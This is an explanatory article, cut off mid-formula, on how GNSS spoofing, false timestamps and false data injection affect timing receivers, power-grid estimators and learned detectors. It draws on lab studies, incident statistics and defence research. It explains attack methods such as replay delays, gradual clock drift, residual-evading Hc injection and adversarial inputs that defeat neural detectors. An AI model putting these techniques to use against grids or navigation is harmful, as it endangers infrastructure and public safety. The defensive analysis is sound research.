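# Robustness of AI systems to spoofed timing, sensor and network inputs

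## What learned systems take from clocks, sensors and networks

Self-driving cars, drones, power grids and telecommunications networks increasingly rely on learned systems, meaning software, such as a neural network, that is trained on data to turn inputs into outputs. A car's software gets its position from a satellite receiver and its view of the road from cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A grid forecaster gets voltages from substations a hundred kilometres away. Each input has a value, a time of measurement and a source, and the learned system usually cannot check any of them. Robustness to spoofed inputs is the degree to which the system keeps working safely, or at least raises an alarm, when one of these is false.

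Most of the equipment that handles timing, sensor and network data before it reaches a learned system involves no learning. Satellite receivers, clocks, network switches and many of the filters that combine sensor readings are rule-based, meaning their designers set the formulas, thresholds and logic explicitly. A false input normally passes through several such devices before a neural network receives their output. Much of the trouble therefore starts upstream, and a good deal of it starts with one faint radio signal that supplies both position and time.

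### Four satellites, four unknowns

A global navigation satellite system (GNSS) is a fleet of satellites that carry atomic clocks. The United States runs GPS, Europe runs Galileo, Russia runs GLONASS and China runs BeiDou. Each satellite broadcasts a repeating code and, on top of it, a slow message that gives the satellite's orbit and clock error. A receiver aligns its own copy of the code with the incoming one to find when the signal left the satellite. It then subtracts that time from the time on its own clock and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get a distance.

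It is a wrong distance, because the receiver keeps time with a cheap quartz crystal. But the crystal's error is the same for every satellite at that moment, which makes it one more unknown to solve for. Engineers call the uncorrected distance a pseudorange, and for satellite i it is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b + εᵢ

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's, c the speed of light, b the amount by which the receiver's clock runs ahead, and εᵢ whatever error the atmosphere and the electronics add. The position has three coordinates, so with b there are four unknowns, and four satellites give four equations. The equations contain a square root and have no simple direct solution by linear algebra. The receiver starts from a guess, replaces the curves by straight lines near that guess, solves for a correction and repeats until the correction is negligible. A timing receiver bolted to a roof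 can manage with a single satellite once the operator has entered its coordinates, since only b is then left.

Light travels 299,792,458 metres in a second, or almost exactly 300 metres in a microsecond. A receiver clock that is one microsecond out would therefore make every distance 300 metres too long or too short if the receiver did not solve for b. OPSGROUP, an association of people in international flight operations, describes the precision required in its *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024). One repetition of the civil GPS code lasts one millisecond and is 300 kilometres long in space, and a receiver has to find its place in that code to within a few nanoseconds to get distances right to a few metres.

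In the same equation, if every signal arrives one microsecond late, each pseudorange grows by 300 metres. The whole increase goes into b, so the receiver sets its clock a microsecond slow but computes the same position. If only one satellite's signal arrives late, the old position no longer satisfies all four equations, and the error affects the coordinates as well as b.

Imitating such signals is not hard. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) compares a satellite's transmitting power to that of a couple of light bulbs, and the signal weakens over more than 20,000 kilometres before it arrives. The format of civil signals is public so that people can build receivers, and most of these signals contain nothing that only the satellite could have produced. (Military signals are encrypted, and Galileo has signed its open navigation message since July 2025.) A stronger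 transmitter on the ground that sends the same codes therefore looks like a set of satellites to an ordinary receiver. OPSGROUP describes a common variant in which the transmitter first raises the noise until it hides the real signals. The receiver can then find only the false signals, and the signal-to-noise ratio it calculates still looks sensible.

When a receiver uses more than four satellites, the equations no longer fit perfectly, and the leftover misfit, called the residual, can expose a bad measurement. Aircraft receivers use a version of this check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, which leaves out each satellite in turn and looks for one solution that fits much better than the rest. It works well for finding a single faulty satellite, but OPSGROUP stresses that its designers never meant it to detect spoofing. A complete set of forged signals that agree with one another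 satisfies the equations as well as a true set. Receivers also store the satellites' orbit data, and one that has stored forged data may still compute wrong positions after it has left the area and picked up the real signals again, sometimes hours later.

### From the satellite to the timestamp

Many installations use GNSS mainly for time rather than position. They pass the time to a disciplined oscillator, a good quartz or rubidium clock that follows the satellites. GNSS time is very steady over days but jitters from one second to the next, while a good oscillator is steady over seconds but drifts over days as it ages and its temperature changes. The device divides its oscillator's frequency down to one pulse per second, measures the gap between that pulse and the receiver's, and adjusts the frequency until the gap closes, slowly enough to average out the jitter. When the satellite signal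 disappears, the oscillator runs on its own, which is called holdover. In the basic design, correction runs only from the satellites to the oscillator, and no third clock corrects the satellite time.

One good clock can then serve a whole substation, data centre or vehicle through the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), which distributes a master clock's time over an ordinary network. With suitable hardware, it is accurate to well under a microsecond. The devices first have to agree on a master. Every candidate regularly announces a description of itself, and every device compares these descriptions in a fixed order: a priority number set by the administrator, the clock's class (which encodes whether it is currently locked to a reference such as GNSS or is in holdover), its stated accuracy, its stability, a second priority number, and finally the device's identity number to break a tie. The first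 field in which two candidates differ decides between them. Since all devices apply the same rule to the same announcements, they select the same master without a vote, and they repeat the comparison if that master stops sending announcements.

This works well when a master can detect its own failure. A master that loses GNSS to jamming lowers its own clock class after a while, and a better clock takes over. Under spoofing, the receiver still has a fix, so the master keeps announcing that it is locked to GNSS and every device keeps following it. In plain PTP, other devices also don't verify these announcements, so a device that announces the best values becomes the master even if those values are false.

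Once there is a master, each follower works out its own error from four timestamps. The master sends a message at t1, the follower receives it at t2, the follower replies at t3 and the master receives the reply at t4. The follower's clock is then ahead of the master's by

[(t2 − t1) − (t4 − t3)] / 2

provided that messages take equally long in both directions. If one direction takes two microseconds longer than the other, the result is off by one microsecond, and the four numbers contain no sign of it. The profile of PTP for vehicles and other time-sensitive networks, gPTP, measures the delay on each link between neighbouring devices and so shortens the path over which this assumption has to hold, though it still needs the assumption. Vehicle makers often fix the master in advance as well, and leave out the choosing.

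The timestamp, the time that a device writes on a measurement, comes last in this chain. Downstream software needs the capture time, the moment when the measurement was physically made. The timestamp can differ from it because the clock is wrong or because the device writes the stamp at the wrong moment. A camera, for example, gathers light for some milliseconds, reads out its chip and sends the picture to a computer. The stamp may mark the start of the exposure, the end of the readout or the arrival of the picture at the computer. For a car moving at 30 metres a second, a timing error of 50 milliseconds corresponds to 1.5 metres of travel.

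### Where the learning begins

The timestamped measurement travels over a network as a message containing a value, a time and usually something that identifies the sender. Receiving software groups measurements with nearby timestamps, shifts them to a common instant, discards those that are too old, and packs the rest into an array of numbers for the model. The table shows the whole chain.

| Step | What happens there | Rule-based or learned | What it cannot check alone |
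|---|---|---|---|
| GNSS receiver | solves for position and clock error | rule-based | whether the signals come from satellites |
| Disciplined oscillator | follows the receiver's pulse | rule-based | whether the pulse is on time |
| PTP | picks a master, computes each device's error | rule-based | the master's description of itself; equal delay both ways |
| Sensor | measures and writes a timestamp | mostly rule-based | whether the light, sound or radio waves come from the scene |
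| Network | carries the message | rule-based | who wrote the message, unless the message is authenticated |
| Alignment and sensor fusion | matches measurements by time, combines them into one estimate | often rule-based (a Kalman filter, for example), sometimes learned | whether a timestamp equals the capture time |
| Perception, forecasting or control model | turns the array into objects, predictions or commands | learned | nearly everything above |

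The boundary varies between systems. Some engineers put trained detectors next to the receiver or on the network to look for interference, and some vehicles combine their sensor data inside a neural network. In the common arrangement, though, the software uses the timestamps to prepare the array and then drops them. A model that receives a camera picture and a lidar scan as a matching pair therefore has no timestamps to show that one is a tenth of a second older than the other.

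### What is false: the content, the time or the source

Engineers use half a dozen terms for interference with this chain, and the literature does not always distinguish them clearly. Most can be distinguished by which of a measurement's three properties is false.

| Term | What the attacker does | Content | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | drowns a signal in interference so that the receiver loses it | missing | missing | missing |
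| Spoofing | sends a false signal or message that the receiver accepts as genuine | usually false | often false | false |
| Replay (for GNSS also meaconing) | sends genuine data again later | genuine | false | genuine author, false sender |
| Signal injection | makes a sensor report a false measurement by acting on it physically with light, sound or radio waves | false | correct | correct |
| False data injection | alters measurements on their way from the sensor to the system that uses them | false | usually correct | correct in appearance |
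| Adversarial input | chooses an input that makes a particular learned model err | may be true | may be correct | may be correct |

Signal injection and false data injection can give a model identical inputs but call for different defences. Suppose a lidar reports a wall where there is none. If an attacker fired laser pulses into the lidar (signal injection), the real device sent the report at the right time over an intact connection, so no check on the message will detect the attack. If an attacker instead rewrote the report on the network (false data injection), the sensor's original reading was correct, and a check on the message could in principle have caught the change.

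Adversarial input is a different kind of category because it is defined in relation to a model, regardless of how the input gets there. If a sticker on a stop sign causes a neural network to misread the sign, the camera has still recorded real light at the correct time. The only error is in that network's reading, and a different network may read the sign correctly. The category can also overlap with the others. An attacker who alters meter readings to mislead a particular forecasting model is both injecting false data and creating an adversarial input.

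An attacker can falsify a receiver's position and time by rebroadcasting genuine satellite signals late. Suppose an antenna at point A picks up all the satellites in view, and a transmitter sends the combined signal to a receiver elsewhere, adding a delay d to the travel time from the satellites to A. Each pseudorange at the receiver is then the distance from that satellite to A, plus c·d. The extra term is the same for all satellites, so it becomes part of the calculated clock error. The receiver reports that it is at A, and its clock ends up slow by d. A ten-microsecond delay adds three kilometres to every pseudorange without moving the reported position away from A. If the victim's antenna is next to the attacker's, even the position looks right and only the time is wrong.

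When a transmitter on the ground rebroadcasts GNSS signals late, the navigation message is unchanged, and a signature on it would still verify. The arrival time is false, however, and a GNSS receiver uses that time as its measurement, whereas for most sensors the content and the time are separate. It is clearest to let "content" mean the message and to treat the delay as a matter of time. The case is then a replay, with genuine content, a false time and a sender who is not the author. It also fits the usual definition of GNSS spoofing, because the receiver accepts the ground transmitter as a set of satellites. This overlap does little harm as long as one remembers that a check on the content will pass.

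Replayed GNSS signals are harder to notice than other replays. If an attacker resends last Tuesday's meter reading today, it still has last Tuesday's timestamp, and any device with a correct clock can reject it as stale. A GNSS receiver sets its clock by the signal being replayed, so it can notice the jump in time only if its own oscillator is good enough. Detecting a message that an attacker holds back and delivers once also depends on having a correct clock, because a search for duplicates will not find it.

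### How common GNSS interference is

The available figures are counts of aircraft and ships, and don't record what software then used the false position or time. They also differ in what they count, and the press has mixed them up. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (November 2026) contains most of the numbers in circulation: 36,253 interference events, which it credits to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency; 41,000 spoofed flights in one month, from what it calls an ICAO workgroup; and a 500 per cent rise, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

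The first number comes from the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA). Faqir (2025), in *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report*, presented identical totals on IATA's behalf at an ICAO regional safety meeting in Doha. From January 2023 to September 2024, IATA's incident database received 25,756 reports of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing, together 0.77 per 1,000 flights. An event was counted only if somebody noticed and reported it. Over the same period, IATA's database of flight recorder data logged 998,073 losses of GPS signal, or 79.85 per 1,000 flights, about a hundred times the reported rate. Neither rate is the share of flights that encountered a jammer. One flight can lose the signal several times, and a loss can have causes other than interference. The two databases also cover different sets of flights (dividing the counts by the rates gives about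 47 million flights in the first and 12.5 million in the second).

The figure of 41,000 spoofed flights between 15 July and 15 August 2024 comes from OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), written by 950 volunteers from across aviation. ICAO's website has a copy, which probably explains the mistake about its origin. The figure is an estimate by the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and its offshoot SkAI Data Services. Aircraft continually broadcast their position by radio, and a spoofed aircraft broadcasts a false one, so analysts can detect spoofing when the position jumps to an impossible place. *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping* (Barodzka, 2026) explains that public interference maps such as GPSJAM and GPSwise use the same broadcasts. Because the method misses some cases, OPSGROUP warns that the true number could be significantly higher. Only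 17,000 of the 41,000 flights had a last good position that analysts could use to assign them to a region, partly because jamming had often come before the spoofing.

There are two 500 per cent figures, one from IATA and one attributed to UNIDIR. IATA's is the increase in spoofing reports per flight; the total number of reports rose by 375 per cent. Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* relays the UNIDIR figure from UN News as an estimate for January to August 2024. UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2026* (2026), the page for the conference that prompted the coverage, has no interference figures. The most likely source is the OPSGROUP workgroup, which gave the same percentage for the same period, though no document confirms this. OPSGROUP's own figures rose from 300 spoofed flights a day at the start of 2024 to 1,500 in August, which is five times as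 many but an increase of 400 per cent.

The percentage means little in any case, because it depends so heavily on the starting point. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows*, from earlier that summer, gives 200 flights a day for the first quarter and about 900 for the second. GPS World's *GNSS spoofing threatens airline safety, alarming pilots and aviation officials* gives a few dozen a day in February and more than 1,100 in August, from the same Zurich analysts. Figures also grow as other sources repeat them. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the association of air navigation providers, cites the workgroup for "more than 3,000 per day" jamming and spoofing incidents in August 2024, twice the number of spoofed flights in the workgroup's key findings.

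Spoofing reached a peak in August 2024, and daily detections had fallen to about 500 flights by the end of that year. Later figures mostly include jamming, so they are not directly comparable. In *Electronic warfare puts commercial GPS users on notice*, an article on interference from Russia, Lemos reports more than 122,000 affected flights in the first four months of 2025, or about 1,000 a day. In April 2026 the founder of SkAI told CNN that interference affected around 900 flights a day, as Hunt reports. Latvia's air navigation provider has the longest consistent series. According to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026), it recorded 26 cases in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, then 379 in the first four months of 2026, 5 per cent fewer than a year before. Together, these figures look more like a high plateau since 2024, with local rises and falls,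 than continuing growth.

Almost none of this jamming and spoofing is aimed at civil aircraft. Armies use it to stop drones and guided weapons, and the OPSGROUP workgroup found no case of a direct attack on a civil aircraft. The numbers are therefore limited evidence about targeted attacks. OPSGROUP notes that civil aviation has so far met the cruder kind of spoofing, in which a transmitter makes every receiver within range report the same distant airport as its position. A more sophisticated transmitter locks on to a single receiver and gradually shifts the position it reports.

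At sea, the number of ships affected by jamming has followed the wars around Iran. Inside GNSS, a trade magazine, cites an estimate by the Maritime Information Cooperation and Awareness Center that jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) reports the same number from a witness at a British parliamentary hearing, who dated it to June 2026. The later date is almost certainly a mistake, because too few ships were then using the strait. UKMTO, the British office that collects reports from merchant ships, counts only 1,450 full transits from 28 February to 6 August 2026 in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), or about nine a day, excluding ships that had switched off their tracking signals.

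After the next war broke out on 28 February 2026, three firms produced counts of affected ships within days. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports two of them. Windward found more than 1,100 affected ships in Emirati, Qatari, Omani and Iranian waters on the first day. Lloyd's List Intelligence logged 1,735 events on 655 vessels up to 3 March, most of them lasting three to four hours, and the daily number rose from 350 to 672. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* reports the third count, from Starboard, which inferred from sudden jumps in ships' tracks that at least 1,000 were in difficulty. The counts probably differ because the firms covered different waters and used different thresholds for what counts as an event. All such counts depend on the positions that ships broadcast, which come from the receivers under attack, and a ship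 that stops broadcasting drops out of the data.

By August 2026 UKMTO said that interference reports had fallen below their March peak and that projectiles were the greater danger. But traffic through the strait was then about 90 per cent below its pre-war level, so there were fewer ships to file reports. In November The National described severe jamming in the Gulf as continuous, with several hundred ships affected on some days. It also said that 98 per cent of the world's recorded GPS jamming occurred there, but it named no source for that figure, which does not fit with the hundreds of cases that Latvia alone recorded in the first months of the year.

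## False GNSS time in timing receivers and power grids

Most of those counts are based on broadcast positions. Clock errors are not publicly recorded in this way, so most of the evidence on false time comes from laboratories, where engineers feed a receiver false signals and monitor its clock output.

### Three timing receivers under attack

Minetto, Polidori and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation on the Actual Robustness of GNSS-based Timing Distribution*, ran such a test on three commercial timing receivers with firmware from 2018, 2019 and 2021. All three received real satellite signals from one antenna, mixed with false ones. A fourth receiver, the same model as the newest, received only the real signals. Each receiver emits one electrical pulse per second, and an oscilloscope showed the four pulses together so that any shift appeared as a gap. The team counted an attack as successful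 once the gap stayed above 32 nanoseconds, the strictest tolerance it lists for synchronising 5G base stations.

Every attack in the test replayed GNSS signals after a delay. In some, the team recorded the signals and played them back 30 minutes or 12 hours later. For a delay of 12.5 milliseconds, it passed live signals through a software-defined radio, which digitises and retransmits them. For the shortest delay, 100 nanoseconds, it used a length of cable. The team tried each attack alone, with jamming, and with a forced restart of the receiver. The table lists the receivers whose pulse moved, by firmware year.

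| Delay of the false signals | Attack alone | With jamming | With a forced restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours or 30 minutes | 2018 | 2018, 2019 | all three |
| 12.5 milliseconds | 2018 (2019 unclear) | all three | all three |
| about 100 nanoseconds | all three | all three | all three |

The newest receiver resisted the old recordings until the team restarted it, after which it had no running clock to compare with the replayed time. When the 12-hour replay worked with the help of jamming, the pulses of the two older receivers shifted by about 400 milliseconds. Their time of day must have been wrong by far more, but a pulse marks only the start of a second, so it cannot show an error larger than one second.

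The 12.5-millisecond delay shifted the pulse by the same amount. (For the 2019 receiver without jamming, the paper's text reports a shift, but its summary table reports none.) With jamming, the newest receiver also put out a shifted pulse for up to ten minutes while it was reporting spoofing and had no valid position. Equipment that takes only the pulse from such a receiver, and not its status messages, would have followed the false time.

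The cable delay shifted the pulse of all three receivers by more than 100 nanoseconds, and none of them raised an alarm. The newest receiver classified the late signals as multipath, which is normally caused by reflections from buildings that reach the antenna slightly after the direct signal. A year earlier, *Experimental Analysis of Intentional Radio-Frequency Attacks on GNSS-based Time Synchronization* (Polidori, 2021) had found that rebroadcast signals moved the pulse by about 200 nanoseconds and were also mistaken for multipath, although the receiver blocked simple spoofing at once. The receiver's estimate of its clock error did jump when the false signals began and again when they stopped, and Minetto and colleagues suggest an alarm triggered by such jumps.

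They also expected signed navigation messages to help, but this now looks less likely because *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) describes attacks that made two commercial receivers accept false positions and past times even though Galileo's signatures passed verification.

The effect of an undetected 100-nanosecond timing error depends on the equipment that uses the pulse. The error exceeds the tightest 5G tolerances but is well within the 1.5 microseconds by which a base station may deviate from absolute time. In power grids, according to *Quantum Protocols for Time Synchronisation and Distribution* (2026), it would use up the entire error allowance of equipment that locates line faults by timing travelling waves. The most common grid instrument that depends on GNSS time needs only microsecond accuracy.

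### From clock error to angle error

The voltage in an alternating-current grid rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, and it peaks at slightly different moments in different places. Engineers express the difference as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. Power flows from the substation whose voltage peaks earlier to the one whose voltage peaks later, and for small angles the flow on a line between substations i and j is roughly

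Pᵢⱼ = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ

where the angles θ are in radians and xᵢⱼ is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) measures the size and angle of the voltage at its substation, and of the currents on the lines that leave it, 30 to 120 times a second. (A phasor is simply that pair of size and angle, drawn as an arrow.) Two substations a hundred kilometres apart have no wave in common to measure against. Each PMU therefore uses an imaginary reference wave that it generates from GNSS time.

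Suppose the true voltage is V·cos(2πft + θ), where f is the grid's frequency, and the PMU's clock runs ahead by Δt. When the clock shows t, the true time is only t − Δt, so the PMU records

V·cos(2πf(t − Δt) + θ) = V·cos(2πft + θ − 2πfΔt)

A clock error of Δt shifts the measured phase angle by 2πfΔt radians, or 360fΔt degrees, where f is the grid frequency, but doesn't affect the magnitude V. An error of one microsecond shifts the angle by 0.0216 degrees at 60 hertz and 0.018 degrees at 50 hertz.

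Engineers usually allow a PMU a total vector error of 1 per cent, which is the distance between the tips of the measured and true arrows as a share of the true arrow's length. For a small rotation, this share is about equal to the angle in radians, so 1 per cent corresponds to 0.01 radians, or 0.573 degrees. At 60 Hz, each microsecond of clock error turns the arrow by 0.0216 degrees, so a clock error of about 26.5 microseconds reaches the limit and leaves no room for any other error in the instrument. On a line with a reactance of 0.1, on the usual scale where 1 unit of power is 100 megawatts, an angle error of 0.01 radians changes the calculated power flow by 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1 units, or 10 megawatts.

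By the same formula, the 100-nanosecond error that no receiver detected turns a 60-hertz phasor by a harmless 0.002 degrees, while the 12.5-millisecond error turns it by 270 degrees. *Vulnerability Analysis of Smart Grids to GPS Spoofing* (Risbud, Gatsis and Taha, 2018) collects angle errors of 52 to 70 degrees from earlier spoofing studies, which correspond to clock errors of 2.4 to 3.2 milliseconds. To cause a large error without triggering an alarm from the receiver, an attacker has to start with a small delay and increase it gradually. Minetto and colleagues did not test this, but they warn that such synchronised spoofing may still succeed against modern receivers.

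*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in Transmission- and Distribution-level PMU Data* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the United States had about 1,700 PMUs in 2014, up from 200 in 2009, and that most are used for monitoring and estimation. But the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission network in the north-western United States, also uses PMU data to trigger automatic protective actions, so a false angle there could switch real equipment.

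### The grid's residual test

A control centre never uses its measurements raw. It first runs a state estimator, a rule-based program that finds the set of voltages across the grid that best explains all the readings together. In its simplified linear form the model is

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of m measurements, x the list of n unknown voltages or angles (the state), e the measurement noise, and H a table of numbers that follows from the grid's wiring. There are more measurements than unknowns, so no state fits them all exactly. The estimator picks the state x̂ with the smallest weighted sum of squared misfits,

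J = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)², with r = z − Hx̂

in which rᵢ is the residual of measurement i and σᵢ the normal size of its noise. If the noise behaves as assumed, J averages m − n. The residual test raises an alarm when J exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets so that honest data exceed it only rarely, for instance 5 per cent of the time. It is the same idea as the integrity check in aircraft receivers.

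Say that two equally accurate meters at the ends of a short line both read 50 megawatts. If an attacker changes one of them to 60, the estimator settles on 55 and each meter is off by 5, which may be enough for an alarm. If the attacker changes both to 60, they agree perfectly and the estimate is 60. The general version of this trick is to add an error of the form Hc, where c is any change to the state that the attacker would like the operator to see:

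z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂, the same as before. The test cannot detect the false readings at any threshold, because they are consistent with a possible state of the grid.

Liu, Ning and Reiter published this attack in 2009, and the literature on false data injection in grids grew out of it. The attacker needs to know H and control enough meters. *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) repeats the original result that any set of more than m − n meters is enough. Its simulated grid, a standard test network with 118 substations, has m = 186 measurements and n = 117 unknown angles, so any 70 meters are enough. A well-chosen set can be much smaller, since changing the angle at one substation affects only the flows on its own lines. However,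 Jiang and colleagues point out that utilities use nonlinear estimators, in which an attack computed from the linear H leaves large residuals.

### Why a false clock gives less freedom

An attacker can also produce false data by spoofing a PMU's clock, which doesn't require breaking into any network but allows a much narrower choice of errors. A clock error corresponding to an angle δ rotates every voltage and current phasor at that substation by δ and leaves its magnitude unchanged. Written as complex numbers, the readings zₙ become e^(jδ)·zₙ. The attacker can therefore choose only δ, whereas one who alters the data directly can choose every entry of c.

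Whether such a rotation passes the residual test depends on the other meters. The current on a line follows from the voltages at its two ends. If a PMU reports its own voltage and the line current both rotated by δ, its readings are consistent with a possible grid in which the far-end voltage has also rotated by δ. The residual therefore stays small unless another meter relates the far-end voltage to the rest of the network. With enough overlapping meters, the test detects the rotation. Rotating every PMU's readings by the same angle would always pass the test but would achieve nothing, because power flows depend only on differences between angles.

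Risbud and colleagues base a defence on this rigidity. They add one unknown angle per PMU to the estimation problem, much as a GNSS receiver adds its own clock error to the unknowns, and alternate between solving for the grid's state and solving for those angles. In simulations on standard test networks, their method identified the attacked PMUs and recovered an accurate state even when a fifth of the units were under attack.

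Gradual spoofing can still evade the ordinary tests. *Undetectable Relentless Incremental GPS-Spoofing Attack on Time Series PMU Measurements* (Khan and Centeno, 2022) simulates an attacker who shifts a PMU's time in steps small enough to keep the residual below its threshold. The attacker times the steps so that their combined effect pushes the calculated flow on a chosen line above the line's limit at peak demand, while the actual flow stays within its normal range. An operator may find an overload plausible at that time and cut off customers to relieve it.

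Comparing neighbouring substations revealed the attack, but the least-squares residual test and a Kalman filter, which predicts each measurement from the previous ones, did not. A real change in load moves the angles at nearby substations in the same direction, while in this attack the angle at the spoofed substation trended in the opposite direction from its neighbours. The demonstration is fairly artificial because it compresses a day's rise in demand into 15 seconds on a 24-substation network. The simulation also adds the angle errors to the data directly, so it does not test whether a real receiver would accept the drifting signal.

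More recent work tries to limit what a patient attacker can gain. *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (2026) concerns a bound on the undetected time error that spoofing can cause, given how well the local oscillator keeps time in holdover. *An Inspection Game for Monitor Design Against GNSS Timing Attacks* (2026) treats monitor design as a game between an attacker and an inspector.

### Learned detectors and the inputs that evade them

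False data of the form Hc obey the laws of physics but may still look unusual, for example by combining flows that have never appeared together on the grid. Learned detectors are supposed to pick this up, and researchers trained many of them from about 2016.

Jiang and colleagues are among the few who used measurements from real grids, taken from ten PMUs on Bonneville's 500-kilovolt network and seven on a network run by three universities. They replaced one PMU's signal with its last value repeated, its recent past played backwards, or its own data at half speed. They then used a support vector machine (a classifier that draws the widest possible boundary between two groups) and a small neural network to detect the false data from how closely the signals of each pair of PMUs moved together over five seconds. Accuracy was between 97.0 and 99.97 per cent, but this overstates how well the detectors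 caught false data, because normal examples far outnumbered false ones. They caught as few as 85 per cent of the false examples when half-speed data was used on the noisier university network. The test set contained only three minutes of recordings per type of attack, and nobody was trying to fool the detectors.

Li and colleagues trained a neural network on 30,000 simulated sets of measurements from the 118-substation grid, half of them containing false data of the form Hc, which leaves the residual unchanged. The neural network caught 98.6 per cent of the false sets. They then simulated an attacker who knew the neural network's internals and used them to find changes to the readings that would make it classify the data as normal. Such changes would normally disturb the residual, so after each step the attacker's program adjusted them until they had the form Hc again. The resulting adversarial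 inputs pass the residual test by construction, and the neural network caught between 0.9 and 18.9 per cent of them, depending on the settings and on which meters the attacker controlled.

These numbers are for a very strong attacker, who knows H and the detector and controls 75 to 90 of 186 meters. The authors chose this attacker, reasoning that a state attacking a grid would have such resources. The numbers therefore represent a worst case and are weak evidence of how a detector would perform against an attacker who lacks this knowledge.

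The study also tested four defences. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities to make it less sensitive to small changes. It caught between about 1 and 58 per cent of the adversarial inputs. The method comes from image recognition, where an attacker must keep changes too small for people to notice, but no such limit applies to changes in meter readings. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs to the training data, raised the share to between 6 and 69 per cent. Training took 650 seconds instead of 10, and with 75 compromised meters the network still never caught more than 15 per cent. An extra network trained only to recognise adversarial inputs did not learn to do so reliably. The suggested reason is that the constraint gives both adversarial and ordinary false data the form Hc, so they look much alike.

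The fourth repair is their own. Before each decision, the detector places the measurements at a random position in a longer list and fills the rest with zeros, so the attacker does not know which network input will receive each reading. With q equally likely positions, an attack tailored to one of them should fail with probability 1 − 1/q. In practice, the share of attacks caught rose clearly but did not follow the formula, because an attack made for one position sometimes worked for others. Padding lowered accuracy on ordinary data by about three percentage points. They concede that an attacker could prepare for many positions at once, though this would take more effort and make the attack less effective. Riva, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid*, extended the method to networks of 14 to 300 substations and call the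 results favourable, but they give no detection rates for the padded detector.

*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) addresses the same doubly constrained attack with moving target defence, a class of protections that keep changing something the attacker relies on.

### The same attack against both kinds of test

The studies so far do not show how the two kinds of test compare, because an attack of the form Hc passes the residual test by definition. A fairer comparison needs an attack that is not built around H, and two papers from late 2026 use one. In both, the attacker has old grid records but does not know the wiring, and trains a neural network to generate complete sets of plausible measurements that replace the real ones. The attacker no longer needs to know H, but must be able to overwrite all the data on its way to the control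 centre.

Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, ran this attack against the residual test and five learned detectors on a simulated grid of 14 substations. They scored each with F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and runs from 0 to 1. The residual test scored 0. Four of the learned detectors had scored at least 0.989 on attacks of the classical Hc type, but all four scored 0 on the new one. The fifth, which had been mediocre on the classical attacks, scored 0.09. On the worst-affected line, the attack typically made the estimated flow wrong by 4.9 megawatts, about 16 per cent of the actual flow, compared with an error of 0.3 megawatts in normal operation.

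The learned detectors had not been trained on this type of attack, so their result mainly shows how poorly they generalise. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), by the same three researchers, explains why the residual test also failed. A network trained to minimise squared error reproduces the predictable part of the data and leaves out the random noise, so its false readings fit the grid model more closely than honest readings do. In the 14-substation grid, the test statistic J averages about 41 for honest data and about 8 for the attack. The usual test misses the attack because it raises an alarm only when J is above 56.9.

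The obvious fix is to raise an alarm when J is too low as well. This needs no training or examples of attacks, and it raised the F1 score from almost 0 to 0.97. Across three kinds of generator and two grids, Liu and colleagues report that the two-sided test caught up to 99 per cent of the attacks, while the usual test caught at most 5 per cent. A small neural network trained on labelled examples of the attack, with J as its only input, scored slightly higher, at 0.995. A network trained on the raw readings with the same labelled examples reached only 0.75, and fell to 0 when operators switched lines in or out, which changed H. The rule for J kept working after such changes because the estimator always uses the current wiring.

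All of these results come from simulations, and the repair has two weaknesses. The standard test assumes that the noise in neighbouring meters is uncorrelated, and when it was correlated, the score fell to about 0.64. Probably more seriously, an attacker who has read these papers can add random noise of the right size to the generated data and bring J back to its normal range. Liu and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt in this way, and the companion paper leaves them to future work.

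There is at least one direct comparison for altered measurements, but none of these studies makes one for false time. Khan and Centeno tried their slow clock attack only on rule-based tests, and the learned detectors in this literature were tested on replayed or altered data. The gap seems to extend beyond power grids. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a study of intrusion detection in industrial networks, reviews earlier work on timing attacks and finds none in which the target was a learned intrusion detector.

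## False timestamps between cameras, lidar and other sensors

Researchers have tested false timestamps directly on the learned systems in self-driving cars. Most of these tests concern the neural network that combines camera images with lidar scans to detect other road users. Cameras usually take 30 to 60 images a second and lidars 10 to 20 scans, so rule-based software must decide which image goes with which scan before the network can combine them.

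### How software pairs a picture with a scan

Many vehicles and robots use ROS 2, a software framework that passes messages between programs, and its usual pairing tool works on timestamps alone. The tool keeps a short queue of recent messages from each sensor. For each picture it finds the scan with the nearest timestamp, and it accepts the pair if

|t₁ − t₂| ≤ τ

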